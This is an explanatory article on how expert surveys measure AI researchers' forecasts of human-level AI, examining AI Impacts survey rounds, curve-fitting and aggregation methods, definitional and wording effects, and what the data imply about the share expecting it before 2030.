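# Do more academics now expect human-level AI before 2030? The evidence, and how to measure changes in expert opinion

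## What the question means

Human-level AI broadly means artificial intelligence that matches people across most or all of the tasks they perform. Researchers call a person's belief about when it will arrive a timeline, which may be a single date or a probability by some date. Expert surveys go back to at least 2009. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues list others from 2011, 2012–13 and every year from 2016 to 2019, and add two of their own from 2022 and 2023. In the 2012–13 survey, reported in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050.

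A newer claim is that short timelines have become more common among academics in the past few years, or at least more acceptable. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, makes a mild version of this claim. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a common name for human-level AI, with no agreed definition. The review says that every group of experts has shortened its estimates, and that AGI before 2030 seems to fall within the range of expert opinion, even if many experts disagree. A few believers would be enough to put a view within that range, so showing that a growing share of academics holds it requires measuring that share more than once.

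### Four quantities

Several different things can lie behind the phrase "academics now expect it sooner":

- The pre-2030 share is the fraction of a defined group who put at least a 50% chance on human-level AI arriving before 1 January 2030.
- The aggregate date is the year in which the group's combined forecast reaches 50%.
- The average probability by 2030 is the mean of the chances that the group's members give to arrival before that date.
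- Willingness to speak is the readiness of people who hold a short timeline to say so under their own names.

The claim is about the share of academics who expect human-level AI before 2030, but the best-known surveys publish an aggregate date. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), a page by AI Impacts, the research group behind Grace and colleagues' surveys, describes how the responses are combined. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fit a gamma distribution, a type of curve that suits waiting times, to each person's three pairs to estimate that person's probability of arrival by any year. They then average all the curves.

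Write F₁(t) for the probability that respondent 1 gives to arrival by year t, and so on up to respondent N. The combined forecast is

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N

F(t) is the average probability that respondents give to human-level AI arriving by year t. The aggregate date is the year when F(t) = 0.5, and the average probability by 2030 is F(2030). The pre-2030 share is the fraction of respondents whose own probability for 2030 is 0.5 or more. It can't be calculated from F, because averaging loses the individual answers.

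Suppose two departments each have ten researchers. In the first, everyone gives a 30% chance of human-level AI before 2030. In the second, three people give 86% and seven give 6%. The average probability is 30% in both, but the share of researchers who think human-level AI is more likely than not before 2030 is zero in the first and 30% in the second.

The average probability limits how large the share can be. Everyone in the pre-2030 group gives a probability of at least 50%, so the share can be at most twice the average. The combined forecast in the 2023 survey gave a 10% chance by 2027 of what the survey calls high-level machine intelligence, a demanding standard. The share of respondents who gave it at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2027 could therefore be anywhere from zero to 20%.

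The aggregate date is an even weaker guide to the share of researchers who expect human-level AI before 2030. If every researcher who now answers 2070 switched to 2045, the aggregate date could fall by many years while the pre-2030 share stayed the same. A median date, such as the one Müller and Bostrom reported, shows whether more or fewer than half the respondents expect arrival before 2030, but little else about the size of that group. Grace and colleagues have posted their anonymised responses, so anyone could calculate the share, but newspapers and later papers repeat the date instead.

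We need separate evidence of academics' willingness to speak, because what they say publicly can differ from what they believe. Fortune (2025) quoted Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, who suggested that company warnings about AGI serve investments that "have to pay off". This public judgement about companies' motives does not reveal what probability he would write on an anonymous form. Silence doesn't necessarily mean doubt, either. In a LessWrong discussion, *What are the strongest arguments for very short timelines*, a commenter who had previously worked in neuroscience described holding back the reasoning behind a short timeline because convincing predictions are also "blueprints for progress". One commenter can't show how common this motive is, but it is distinct from fear of colleagues' ridicule.

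Whether a view has become acceptable also depends on what people think others in their field believe. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would exist. About 44% answered "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". These beliefs could shift from one year to the next, and make people bolder, without any change in timelines.

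### Who counts as an academic

Most of the evidence comes from people who publish research, not all of whom work at universities. Grace explains in *FAQ*, a post about the survey's methods, that the team writes to every author it can contact from a set of leading venues. Since 2023 there have been six: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the Journal of Machine Learning Research. Company laboratories also publish in these venues, so the survey invites their researchers too.

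The sample includes company staff but under-represents them. Grace and colleagues checked public information on 369 people who had answered the 2023 survey and 589 who had not, and found industry researchers only 61% as common among those who answered. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), a Hungarian news report on the next round, held in December 2024, relays the survey team's warning that the sample probably under-represents researchers at the companies building the most advanced systems, because those companies publish less and less at the venues the survey draws from. If so, the mix of respondents may be drifting towards universities, which could explain some of the change between rounds.

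A survey of academic opinion has to record each respondent's employer and report university staff separately. It also needs a rule for whether to count a professor who spends half the week at a company as an academic. Different rules give different shares of academics who expect human-level AI before 2030, so changing the rule between rounds would make the comparison unreliable.

Neuroscientists are a separate population, and the AI Impacts series cannot show what they think because none of its six venues is a neuroscience venue (NeurIPS is chiefly a machine-learning conference). There is little reason to expect the two groups to agree. Grace and colleagues argue that AI researchers deserve a hearing because they know the technology and have watched it progress, but add that they are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Neuroscientists know the human brain, and a human-level machine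 would have to match what the brain can do, though not necessarily how it works. But a career in neuroscience does not by itself make someone familiar with current AI systems. A neuroscientist might think human-level AI is far off because the brain does things that no model does, or close because some brain function looks simpler than people suppose.

Pooling the two groups would also make the result depend on who was invited. Suppose 30% of AI researchers and 10% of neuroscientists belonged to the pre-2030 group. A sample with equal numbers of each would show 20%, and a sample with four AI researchers for every neuroscientist would show 26%, even though nobody's opinion had changed.

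### HLMI, FAOL and AGI

Grace and colleagues gave each respondent one of two definitions of human-level performance. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) exists when, for every occupation, machines could be built to do the job better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked both groups to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service.

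As defined, HLMI and FAOL nearly coincide, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Yet respondents in 2016, 2022 and 2023 consistently put FAOL more than sixty years after HLMI, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the instruction about adoption rules out that reading. If analysts can read the question that way, some respondents probably do too.

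Definitions of AGI vary more widely. Sarma and colleagues mean systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains, which is much easier to achieve than HLMI's "every". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey of the institute's standing panel of experts and forecasters. The survey excludes physical work and defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, judged against 2025 performance. The system may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour, whereas HLMI requires machines to be cheaper than human workers. A footnote to the same post instead describes AGI as a commercial system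 that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

Whether a researcher expects human-level AI before 2030 can depend on which definition a survey uses. For example, she might believe that by 2028 software will do nearly all desk work as well as a very good professional, at about twice the price, but that robots able to wire a house or perform surgery for less than an electrician or a surgeon costs will not exist until the 2050s. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's main definition, her date is 2028. Under HLMI, which covers every task, including wiring and surgery, her date is in the 2050s. If one survey used HLMI and another used the Institute's definition three years later, they could report a surge in short timelines among people who had not changed their minds.

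Sarma and colleagues conclude that differing definitions explain some of the disagreement over timelines but not all of it. People with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. The report was drafted mainly by language models, under human direction and review.

### Fixed dates and rolling horizons

"Before 2030" has a fixed end date, while the end of "within ten years" moves forward with the calendar. The two meant the same thing at the start of 2020, but in December 2026 "before 2030" means within just over three years. A researcher who said "ten years away" in 2019 meant 2029, and so expected human-level AI before 2030. If the same researcher gives the same answer today, they mean 2036 and no longer expect it before 2030.

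The effect also applies to people who think in probabilities. Suppose someone believes that human-level AI, if it has not yet arrived, has a 7% chance of arriving in any given year. At the start of 2020, this person's probability of arrival before 2030 was 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. With three years left, it is 1 − 0.93³, or about 20%. The person has left the pre-2030 group because seven years passed without human-level AI, although their view of the difficulty has not changed. So a pre-2030 share that held steady between 2020 and 2026 would suggest that many people had shortened their timelines.

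Questions with a rolling horizon, such as "within ten years", mislead in the opposite direction. Someone who has always predicted 2035 joins the "within ten years" group in 2025, even though their forecast hasn't changed.

The AI Impacts surveys all use rolling horizons, which are counted from the date of the survey. Half of the respondents to the HLMI question give their probability that it will exist in 10, 20 and 40 years, and the other half say how many years will pass before they would put the chance at 10%, 50% and 90%. In October 2023 the shortest of the stated periods ended in 2033, so the first half gave no probability for any date as early as 2030. Their figure for 2030 has to be extrapolated from a curve fitted to their answers for later dates.

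Published comparisons mix the two measures, and the same answers can look like a small change or a large one. The aggregate date for HLMI moved 19 years earlier, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the December 2024 round. The wait, as Portfolio reports it, shrank by 27 years, from 45 to 18. The eight-year difference is the time between the surveys. The 2042 date also falls inside the range that Müller and Bostrom reported from 2012–13, although the wait was then about 27 to 37 years. The samples differ, so this last comparison only illustrates the arithmetic.

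A further complication is that some researchers think AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on a poll of 103 researchers that Cybernews ran in October 2026, puts the proportion at 22.3%. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks for which it was not originally trained. Under that definition these researchers belong in the pre-2030 group, but they are judging that present systems meet the definition rather than making a forecast. A colleague who reads "well-trained person" more strictly might say 2035, even while agreeing with them about everything that machines can and cannot do today.

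A stricter definition doesn't remove the difficulty either, because somebody has to judge when a system meets it. The Forecasting Research Institute handles this by asking when more than half of its panelists will agree that AGI exists. That makes the question easier to settle later, but the answer then depends partly on what panelists believe about their colleagues. A panelist who is sure that AGI already exists, but expects the others to take ten years to agree, should answer 2036.

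## Repeated surveys of published AI researchers

A repeated survey asks the same questions of a fresh sample of the same kind of people in different years. The longest-running on AI timelines is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. Grace, who led every round, writes that the questions have stayed the same apart from a few additions and small edits to keep the task descriptions accurate. Respondents' forecasts have moved towards earlier dates, mostly since 2022.

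### The four rounds

In 2016 and 2022 the team invited authors from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 it added the other four venues. The table gives the number of people whose answers the team analysed, the aggregate date for HLMI, and how far away that date was at the time of the survey.

| Round | When people answered | Venues | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | Wait |
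|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 | 2 | 352 | 2061 | 45 years |
| 2022 | June to August 2022 | 2 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 37 or 38 years |
| 2023 | October 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 years |
| 2024 | December 2024 | 6 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 years |

The 2022 round has two dates because Grace and colleagues first reported 2059, then got 2060 after changing some code and improving their data cleaning. The difference is only a year, but the total change between 2016 and 2022 was no more than two years.

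The date then moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds and another five years earlier between the 2023 and 2024 rounds, with about fourteen months between rounds. Grace and colleagues tested whether the larger shift could be due to sampling chance, using only respondents who gave their forecasts in years. Yuen's test, which compares averages after trimming the most extreme answers, gave a p-value of 0.0001, so a difference that large would be very unlikely if opinion had stayed the same. The date for FAOL also moved earlier, from 2164 in the 2022 round to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024.

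OpenAI launched ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Grace and colleagues also mention GPT-4, two widely publicised letters about AI safety and the first moves towards regulation. Researchers may have revised their forecasts because they saw what the new systems could do, or because people around them had begun to talk about human-level AI. The survey can't separate these explanations. In 2016, 67% of respondents said progress in their own area of AI had been faster in the second half of their time there than in the first. The figure was 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023, so the 13-year drop came with only a four-point rise in the share who had noticed progress speeding up in their own area.

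Other forecasts moved much less than the HLMI date. Grace and colleagues asked identical questions in 2022 and 2023 about when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry. The forecast dates moved one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 moving later. Of the 18 tasks that the 2016 survey also covered, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys than in 2016.

The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2029 in the 2022 survey and by 2027 in the 2023 survey. The 10% date therefore moved two years earlier, compared with thirteen years for the 50% date. The 10% date is more relevant to 2030 because it is much closer.

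For the latest round, Portfolio reports, the team e-mailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the six venues during 2023. It received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Those people sent almost a quarter of the replies, so the number of invitations is only a rough guide to the number of eligible researchers. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle ends "sooner than we thought".

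### How three answers become a curve

Half of the respondents give years and half give probabilities, so the analysts have to turn both kinds of answer into full probability curves before combining them.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tabulates the raw answers from the 2023 round. Among people who gave years, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for a 50% chance and 50 years for a 90% chance.

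The analysts look for a gamma distribution that passes close to the three points. A gamma distribution has two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ, and the probability that HLMI arrives within t years is

G(t) = [1 / (Γ(k) θᵏ)] × ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx

where Γ(k) is a constant that depends on k and makes the total probability equal to one. The scale stretches or squeezes the curve along the time axis, and the shape determines how quickly it rises at the start. The analysts choose the k and θ that make this sum as small as possible:

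[0.1 − G(5)]² + [0.5 − G(20)]² + [0.9 − G(50)]²

Each term is the squared gap between the respondent's answer and the curve's value. For this respondent, a shape of 1.5 and a scale of about 17 years work well. The curve gives 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20 years and 88% at 50 years, so only the last answer is slightly off. The curve also gives probabilities for dates the survey didn't ask about. For the start of 2030, a little over six years after October 2023, it gives about 13%.

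The analysts repeat this for everyone and average the curves to get the combined forecast.

A few very large answers would dominate an average of the years themselves. Among 2023 respondents who gave years, the median wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, while the mean was 1,310 years.

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't always match three points. Adamczewski found that when the fit is bad, the curve often matches two of the points closely and misses the third. For example, one respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. This happens because the curves are fitted using the sum of squares, which treats a gap of five percentage points as equally serious everywhere. But moving from 94% to 99% is a larger change of opinion than moving from 50% to 55%, because it cuts the chance of being wrong from about 1 in 17 to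 1 in 100. Adamczewski recommends using log loss instead, which penalises errors near 0% and 100% more heavily.

These poor fits have a limited effect on the pre-2030 share among people who gave years, because the curve always missed their 10% or 90% point, never the 50% one. People count toward this share if their 50% date falls before 2030, and the fitted curve mostly preserves that date. People who gave probabilities are a harder case, because their value for 2030 depends on how the chosen curve behaves before the first point they supplied.

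### What the reanalysis changed

AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* is a short post that presents Adamczewski's report and the open-source code he wrote for it. He made four changes to the original analysis:

- He replaced the gamma distribution with flexible curves that pass exactly through each respondent's three points.
- He combined respondents' curves by taking the median probability at each date instead of the mean.
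- He merged the HLMI and FAOL answers into a single forecast, giving them equal weight.
- He showed how widely individual respondents differed, by shading the area that contains the middle half of their curves.

In the original analysis, the combined HLMI forecast reached 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. Adamczewski's forecast, based on the same survey, reached 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. His 50% date is 26 years later than the original one, a larger difference than the 19-year fall in the HLMI date between 2016 and 2024.

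Most of the difference comes from merging the HLMI and FAOL answers. When Adamczewski kept the two questions separate, his methods gave 50% dates very similar to the original ones. The flexible curves barely changed the combined forecast, even though they fitted some individuals' answers much better.

Adamczewski argues for merging because the two questions describe nearly the same event, and because people who cite the survey usually choose the earlier date. Of 20 articles he checked that cited the 2023 results, seven reported at least one of the two forecasts. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. This is a small sample, but it explains why most readers have seen 2047 and few have seen 2116. Whether merging is right depends on whether respondents had the same event in mind for both questions, and Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that it is an improvement.

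Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. He considered other methods, but most of them failed. One was the geometric mean of odds, which gives extreme forecasts more weight. If two people give 1% and 10%, their ordinary average is 5.5%. If the first person gives 0.1% instead, the average barely changes, at 5.05%, although that person now thinks the event is ten times less likely. The geometric mean of odds would fall from about 3.2% to 1.0%. Adamczewski couldn't use it because many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%, and a single such answer forces the whole result to 0% or 100%.

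The median has an advantage over the mean for measuring how many researchers expect human-level AI before 2030. When a median curve reaches 50%, half of the respondents give at least a 50% chance of human-level AI by that date. A mean curve can reach 50% when fewer than half hold that view, because a few very confident people can pull it up.

The same reasoning works for any other fraction. In Adamczewski's merged forecast, the middle half of respondents gave full automation by 2048 a probability between 1% and 60%, and the median was 20%. A quarter therefore gave more than 60%, so between a quarter and a half thought full automation more likely than not by 2048. With a curve for every percentile of respondents, one could find the share who thought it more likely than not before 2030 by identifying the curve that reaches 50% at the start of that year.

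The 2047 result is the median of the averaged forecast, not the median respondent's answer. Sarma and colleagues call it a median estimate and Grace and colleagues call it the "median year", which has caused some confusion. Among respondents who gave years, the median wait for a 50% chance was 20 years, which implies 2043. Among those who gave probabilities, the median answer reached 50% only at 40 years, which implies 2063.

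The shaded band around the original forecast can also mislead. It is a 95% confidence interval for the average, and it narrowed in 2023 because more people answered, not because researchers agreed more. Adamczewski points out that a band containing 95% of individual forecasts would cover almost the entire chart.

### How many expected HLMI before 2030

The pre-2030 share can be at most twice the average probability by 2030, so the combined forecast sets an upper limit on it. The 2023 round's combined forecast was 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. A straight line between those points gives 16% by 2030, so the share can't be more than 32%. It would reach 32% only if 32% of respondents gave exactly 50% and everyone else gave 0%.

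The real forecast rises faster at first than the straight line. It reaches 20% in 2031, so its value for 2030 is about 17.5% and the ceiling is about 35%. The 2022 round gave 10% by 2029 and 50% by 2060, and a similar calculation produces an average of about 11% and a ceiling of about 23%.

The upper limit on the share rose between 2022 and 2023, but the share itself may not have. It could have been 15% in 2022 and 10% in 2023 and stayed within both limits. In the published forecasts, the average probability by 2030 rose by about half, which makes growth in the share plausible. But the average could also have risen because many people became slightly less doubtful, while hardly anybody crossed the 50% line.

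The raw answers from 2023 allow a much tighter estimate. Among people who gave years, the 15th percentile of the wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 7 years. Seven years from October 2023 is October 2030, so anyone who expected HLMI before 2030 must have answered 6 years or fewer. At most about 15% of this half of the sample did so. The share was probably close to 15%, because people tend to choose round numbers such as 5 or 10 and few are likely to have answered exactly 7.

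The answers from people who gave probabilities imply a similar limit. For ten years ahead, meaning October 2033, their median was 10%, their mean was 18.3% and their 85th percentile was 50%, so at most about 15% of them gave more than 50%. Anyone who gave exactly 50% for 2033 would give less than 50% for 2030, unless they saw no chance of HLMI arriving between the two dates. The share of this half who expected HLMI before 2030 was therefore also at most about 15%, and perhaps well below it, since someone who gave 60% for 2033 might have given only 40% for 2030.

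At the end of 2023, no more than about one in seven of the published AI researchers who answered thought HLMI more likely than not before 2030. If the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question were split into two groups of about equal size, the sampling error on a 15% share in either group would be about 2.5 percentage points each way. The people who did not answer are a larger source of uncertainty.

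The median probability for 2033 was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, which indicates that most people gave low probabilities and a minority gave high ones. Adamczewski saw the same pattern in the fitted forecasts, where the mean starts above the median and falls below it in later decades. A fairly small group therefore accounts for a large part of the average probability for the near future. The average would rise noticeably if that group grew, but it would also rise if its current members gave higher probabilities.

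Portfolio gives the 50% date for the December 2024 round but not the 10% date or the distribution of answers, so these calculations can't be repeated for that round. If the 50% date is 2042, the probability for 2030 could be almost anything below 50%.

If the wait for every probability shrank by a quarter, as the wait for a 50% chance did (from 24 years to 18), the average probability of HLMI by 2030 would have risen only from about 17.5% to 20%. The forecast would still reach 10% in 2027, as it did in the 2023 round. The whole forecast can't have moved five years earlier, because it would then have given a 10% chance of HLMI by 2022, two years before anyone answered.

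On this assumption, the pre-2030 share might not have changed at all. A person whose 50% wait was 7 years in October 2023 would give a wait of just over 5 years in December 2024. Their date would move from October 2030 to about March 2030, which is still too late to count. The aggregate date could therefore fall by five years with almost no growth in the group that expects HLMI before 2030, or with substantial growth if people who already had short timelines shortened them by more than everyone else did. The individual answers are needed to tell which happened.

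### Whether the rounds are comparable

The aggregate date had its largest drop, 13 years, in the 2023 round, when the team also made its largest change to the sample by going from two venues to six. The new venues are unlikely to explain that drop. Two of them, AAAI and IJCAI, cover a wider range of AI topics than the original conferences, so researchers who publish there might have had different expectations, but Grace and colleagues compared the two sets of respondents and found that their opinions were similar. The new venues can't explain the further drop in 2024, when the team used the same six again.

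The mix of people publishing in those venues can change too. In the 2023 survey, respondents who did their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. If such researchers make up a growing share of authors, the aggregate date will move earlier even if nobody changes their mind. But this effect is too small to explain the change between 2022 and 2023, because even replacing a sample with no Asian-educated respondents with one made up entirely of them would have moved the date by only about 11 years. To move the date five years earlier between 2023 and 2024, their share would have had to rise by roughly 45 percentage points in fourteen months.

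Changes in the analysis could also affect the comparison. Adamczewski wrote that AI Impacts planned to use his code in later rounds, and the code lets analysts choose between the old methods and his alternatives. The team evidently did not merge the two questions in the 2024 round, since Portfolio reports separate dates for HLMI and FAOL. If the team switched to medians or flexible curves, the 50% date for HLMI would probably have changed little, because Adamczewski's results for that date were close to the originals. Estimates for 2030 would be more sensitive to the switch, since the median forecast is well below the mean in the early years.

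Each round also surveys people who published in a recent year, and many of them are new to the field. In 2023 the median respondent had spent five years in the area of AI where they had worked longest, so many of them were probably not publishing at these conferences in 2016. The surveys can show that published researchers as a group now give earlier dates than in 2016, but not how much of the difference comes from individuals who changed their minds and how much from newcomers with shorter timelines. Both would increase the share of academics who expect human-level AI soon, but only changes of mind would support the idea that sceptical academics have been persuaded.

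The headline dates also combine university and company researchers. Grace writes that the team compared industry and academic respondents' answers on human extinction in 2023, and that both groups gave a median probability of at least 5%. The team therefore knew where at least some respondents worked and could compare their timelines in the same way. A separate date for university researchers would matter more with each round if, as the team suspects, the companies that build the most advanced systems are disappearing from the sample. Until such a comparison is available, the estimate of about 15% or less describes published AI researchers in general, and the figure for academics could be higher or lower.

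The answers are also old. AI Impacts lists no round after December 2024, and the results of that round took 21 months to appear, compared with about three months for the 2023 results. The aggregate date moved by 13 years in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Two years have now passed since the last forecasts in the series, so even a full analysis of the latest round would only show how many published researchers expected HLMI before 2030 when 2030 was still five years away.

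## Experiments on how the question is worded

A wording effect is a difference in answers caused by how a question is phrased. The AI Impacts surveys can reveal these effects because the team randomly gives respondents different versions of some questions. The groups differ only by chance, so a large difference between their answers must come from the question. In the latest round, one such difference was about three times as large as the total change in the HLMI date since 2016.

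### Asking for a year or for a probability

Half of the AI Impacts respondents give years for fixed probabilities, and the other half give probabilities for fixed years. A researcher with a settled view would give consistent answers to both versions. If she thinks there is a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years, she should answer "20 years" when asked about a 50% chance and "50%" when asked about 20 years.

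In practice, the two forms of the question produce very different answers. Grace and colleagues gave each respondent only one form throughout the survey, to avoid confusion. In 2023, the forecast from people asked to give years reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years, while the forecast from people asked to give probabilities took 34 years. The probability form also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

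The same gap appears in the raw answers. The median wait for a 50% chance was 20 years, but the median probability for 20 years ahead was only 30%. Adamczewski found a similar pattern for single occupations. Among people who gave years, only about 15% put the 50% date for automating a retail salesperson's job in 2043 or later. Among people who gave probabilities, about half made the equivalent forecast, a chance of 50% or less by 2043.

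Grace and colleagues don't explain the effect. People may treat the dates in the question as a hint about what is reasonable. Someone who sees "10, 20 and 40 years" may spread low, medium and high probabilities across them, whereas someone who sees "10%, 50% and 90%" has to come up with the years on their own. The team could test this by giving some respondents 5, 10 and 20 years instead.

The 17-year gap describes the middle of the forecast, so it doesn't show how much the form of the question affects the pre-2030 share. In each group, between 15% and 50% of respondents gave HLMI at least a 50% chance within ten years. The two shares could be nearly equal or very different, and only the individual answers would show which.

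The effect did not appear in a survey on another subject. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning the ability to perceive and feel from its own point of view (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). They randomly gave each person one of the two forms of the question, fitted a curve to each person's answers and compared the 50% dates. The p-value was 0.882, so if the form made no difference, a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur almost nine times in ten.

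This is only weak evidence against a wording effect among researchers, because the test appears to pool them with the public. The researchers' raw answers do differ between the two forms of the question. Those who gave probabilities put the chance by 2100 at a median of 70%, while those who gave years reached 90% by the same date. The AI Impacts data show a gap in the same direction. For 2034 the gap is reversed. The median probability was 25%, while a straight line between the other group's dates for 10% (2030) and 50% (2050) gives 18%.

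Dreksler and colleagues also point out that people who had to give years could not answer "never", which may have made their forecasts too early. Anyone who gives "never" more than a 10% chance cannot truthfully name a year by which the chance reaches 90%. In a separate question, the median researcher gave "never" exactly 10%, so the problem affected a large part of the sample. Müller and Bostrom also asked for years, but avoided the problem by including a box for "never".

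The size of the effect therefore seems to depend on the topic, the dates offered and whether "never" is an option. Using the two-to-one ratio from AI Impacts to convert another poll's results would be a mistake.

### Tasks or occupations

The difference between the forecast dates for HLMI, which concerns tasks, and FAOL, which concerns occupations, is much larger. Fewer people answer the FAOL question (774 in 2023). The table shows the date by which the forecast chance of each reaches 50% in each round, and the last column divides the wait for FAOL by the wait for HLMI.

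| Round | HLMI | FAOL | Gap | Ratio of waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 |

The gap is smaller for earlier dates. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 10% chance of FAOL by 2037, ten years later than for HLMI. But the choice of question still matters a lot for 2030. Among people who gave probabilities, the 85th percentile for October 2033 was 10% for FAOL and 50% for HLMI. Among people who gave years, the 15th percentile of the wait for a 50% chance was 20 years for FAOL and 7 for HLMI. So while up to about 15% of respondents expected HLMI before 2030, probably no more than a few per cent expected FAOL by then.

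Grace and colleagues offer several possible explanations, and each makes a different prediction.

If the two questions describe the same event, the gap comes only from the wording. Someone who answered both, one after the other, should then notice the conflict and bring the two dates together. The published results can't show whether people would do this, because separate groups answered the two questions.

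The order of the questions may also matter. Before the FAOL question, respondents forecast when machines could do the work of a truck driver, a surgeon, a retail salesperson and an AI researcher. They also named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and put a date on it. FAOL can't come before that date, so they had just committed themselves to a late answer. People who got the HLMI question did no such exercise. If this explains the gap, FAOL dates should move earlier when the question comes first, and HLMI dates should move later when people must first name the hardest task they can think of. The results give some indirect support for this. Between 2016 and 2022, the FAOL date moved 28 years later and the dates for three of the four occupations also moved later, while the HLMI date hardly changed.

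The HLMI question also told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", and the FAOL question did not. People who answered the FAOL question may therefore have allowed for wars or other disasters. If they did, adding the same sentence to that question should narrow the gap. This can't be the main explanation, though. In 2023 the mean probability of arrival within 20 years was 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL. For disruption alone to account for the difference, respondents would have to believe there was about a 65% chance that something would halt progress within 20 years (1 − 12.3/34.7).

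Finally, respondents may not think of an occupation as a bundle of tasks. They may feel that a surgeon's job includes responsibility and trust, which no list of operations covers, or they may think about whether hospitals would really replace surgeons, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. In that case the gap would remain even when the same person answered both questions. If only some people read FAOL this way, the FAOL answers should also split into two groups. Adamczewski found such a split for 2080 and 2100, with one cluster of fitted FAOL forecasts near 0% and another near 100%. The HLMI forecasts never divide so sharply. The clusters could equally reflect real disagreement about the technology, so they are only weak evidence that people read the question differently.

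Another question gives a rough cross-check. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how far their own areas of AI had moved towards human-level performance while they had worked in them, then extrapolated each person's rate of progress. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, close to the 24-year wait for HLMI and far from the 93-year wait for FAOL. This doesn't settle the matter, because reaching human level in one area of AI is a smaller achievement than automating every job.

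Adamczewski, who merges the HLMI and FAOL questions, finds the usual practice inconsistent. The AI Impacts team reports the two separately because the wording changes the answers, but it combines answers given as years with answers given as probabilities, even though the wording changes those answers too. He acknowledges that a purist might call expert opinion on these questions "undefined or unstable" rather than say that experts disagree.

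### Forecasting what the panel will say

The Forecasting Research Institute had a different wording problem in its standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). One question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. Panelists had to forecast what percentage of the panel, looking back at the end of 2030, would choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average forecast for the rapid scenario was 23%.

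The Institute's report originally presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. A pseudonymous writer, titotal, in *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*, objected that a forecast of how people will vote is not a probability that something will happen. Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If progress is rapid, she expects 90% of the panel to say so, and if it isn't, she expects 20% to say so anyway. Her best forecast of the vote for "rapid" is then

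0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.36

or 36%, well above her own probability. This is the best answer because the Institute scores the question by squared error, which rewards people for giving the average of the possible results. If it scored by absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two results.

The published average answer of 23% is compatible with different average probabilities of rapid progress. If all the experts shared her opinion of the panel, their average probability would be only about 4%, since 0.04 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.2 is roughly 0.23. If they expected the panel to be unanimous and correct, it would be 23%.

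Many panelists may have answered a different question from the one they were asked. The question was three and a half pages long, most of it describing the scenarios, and didn't end with a reminder of what to forecast. David Mathers, a skilled forecaster on the panel, has said that he misread it. The 23% is therefore probably a mixture of vote forecasts and ordinary probabilities, in unknown proportions.

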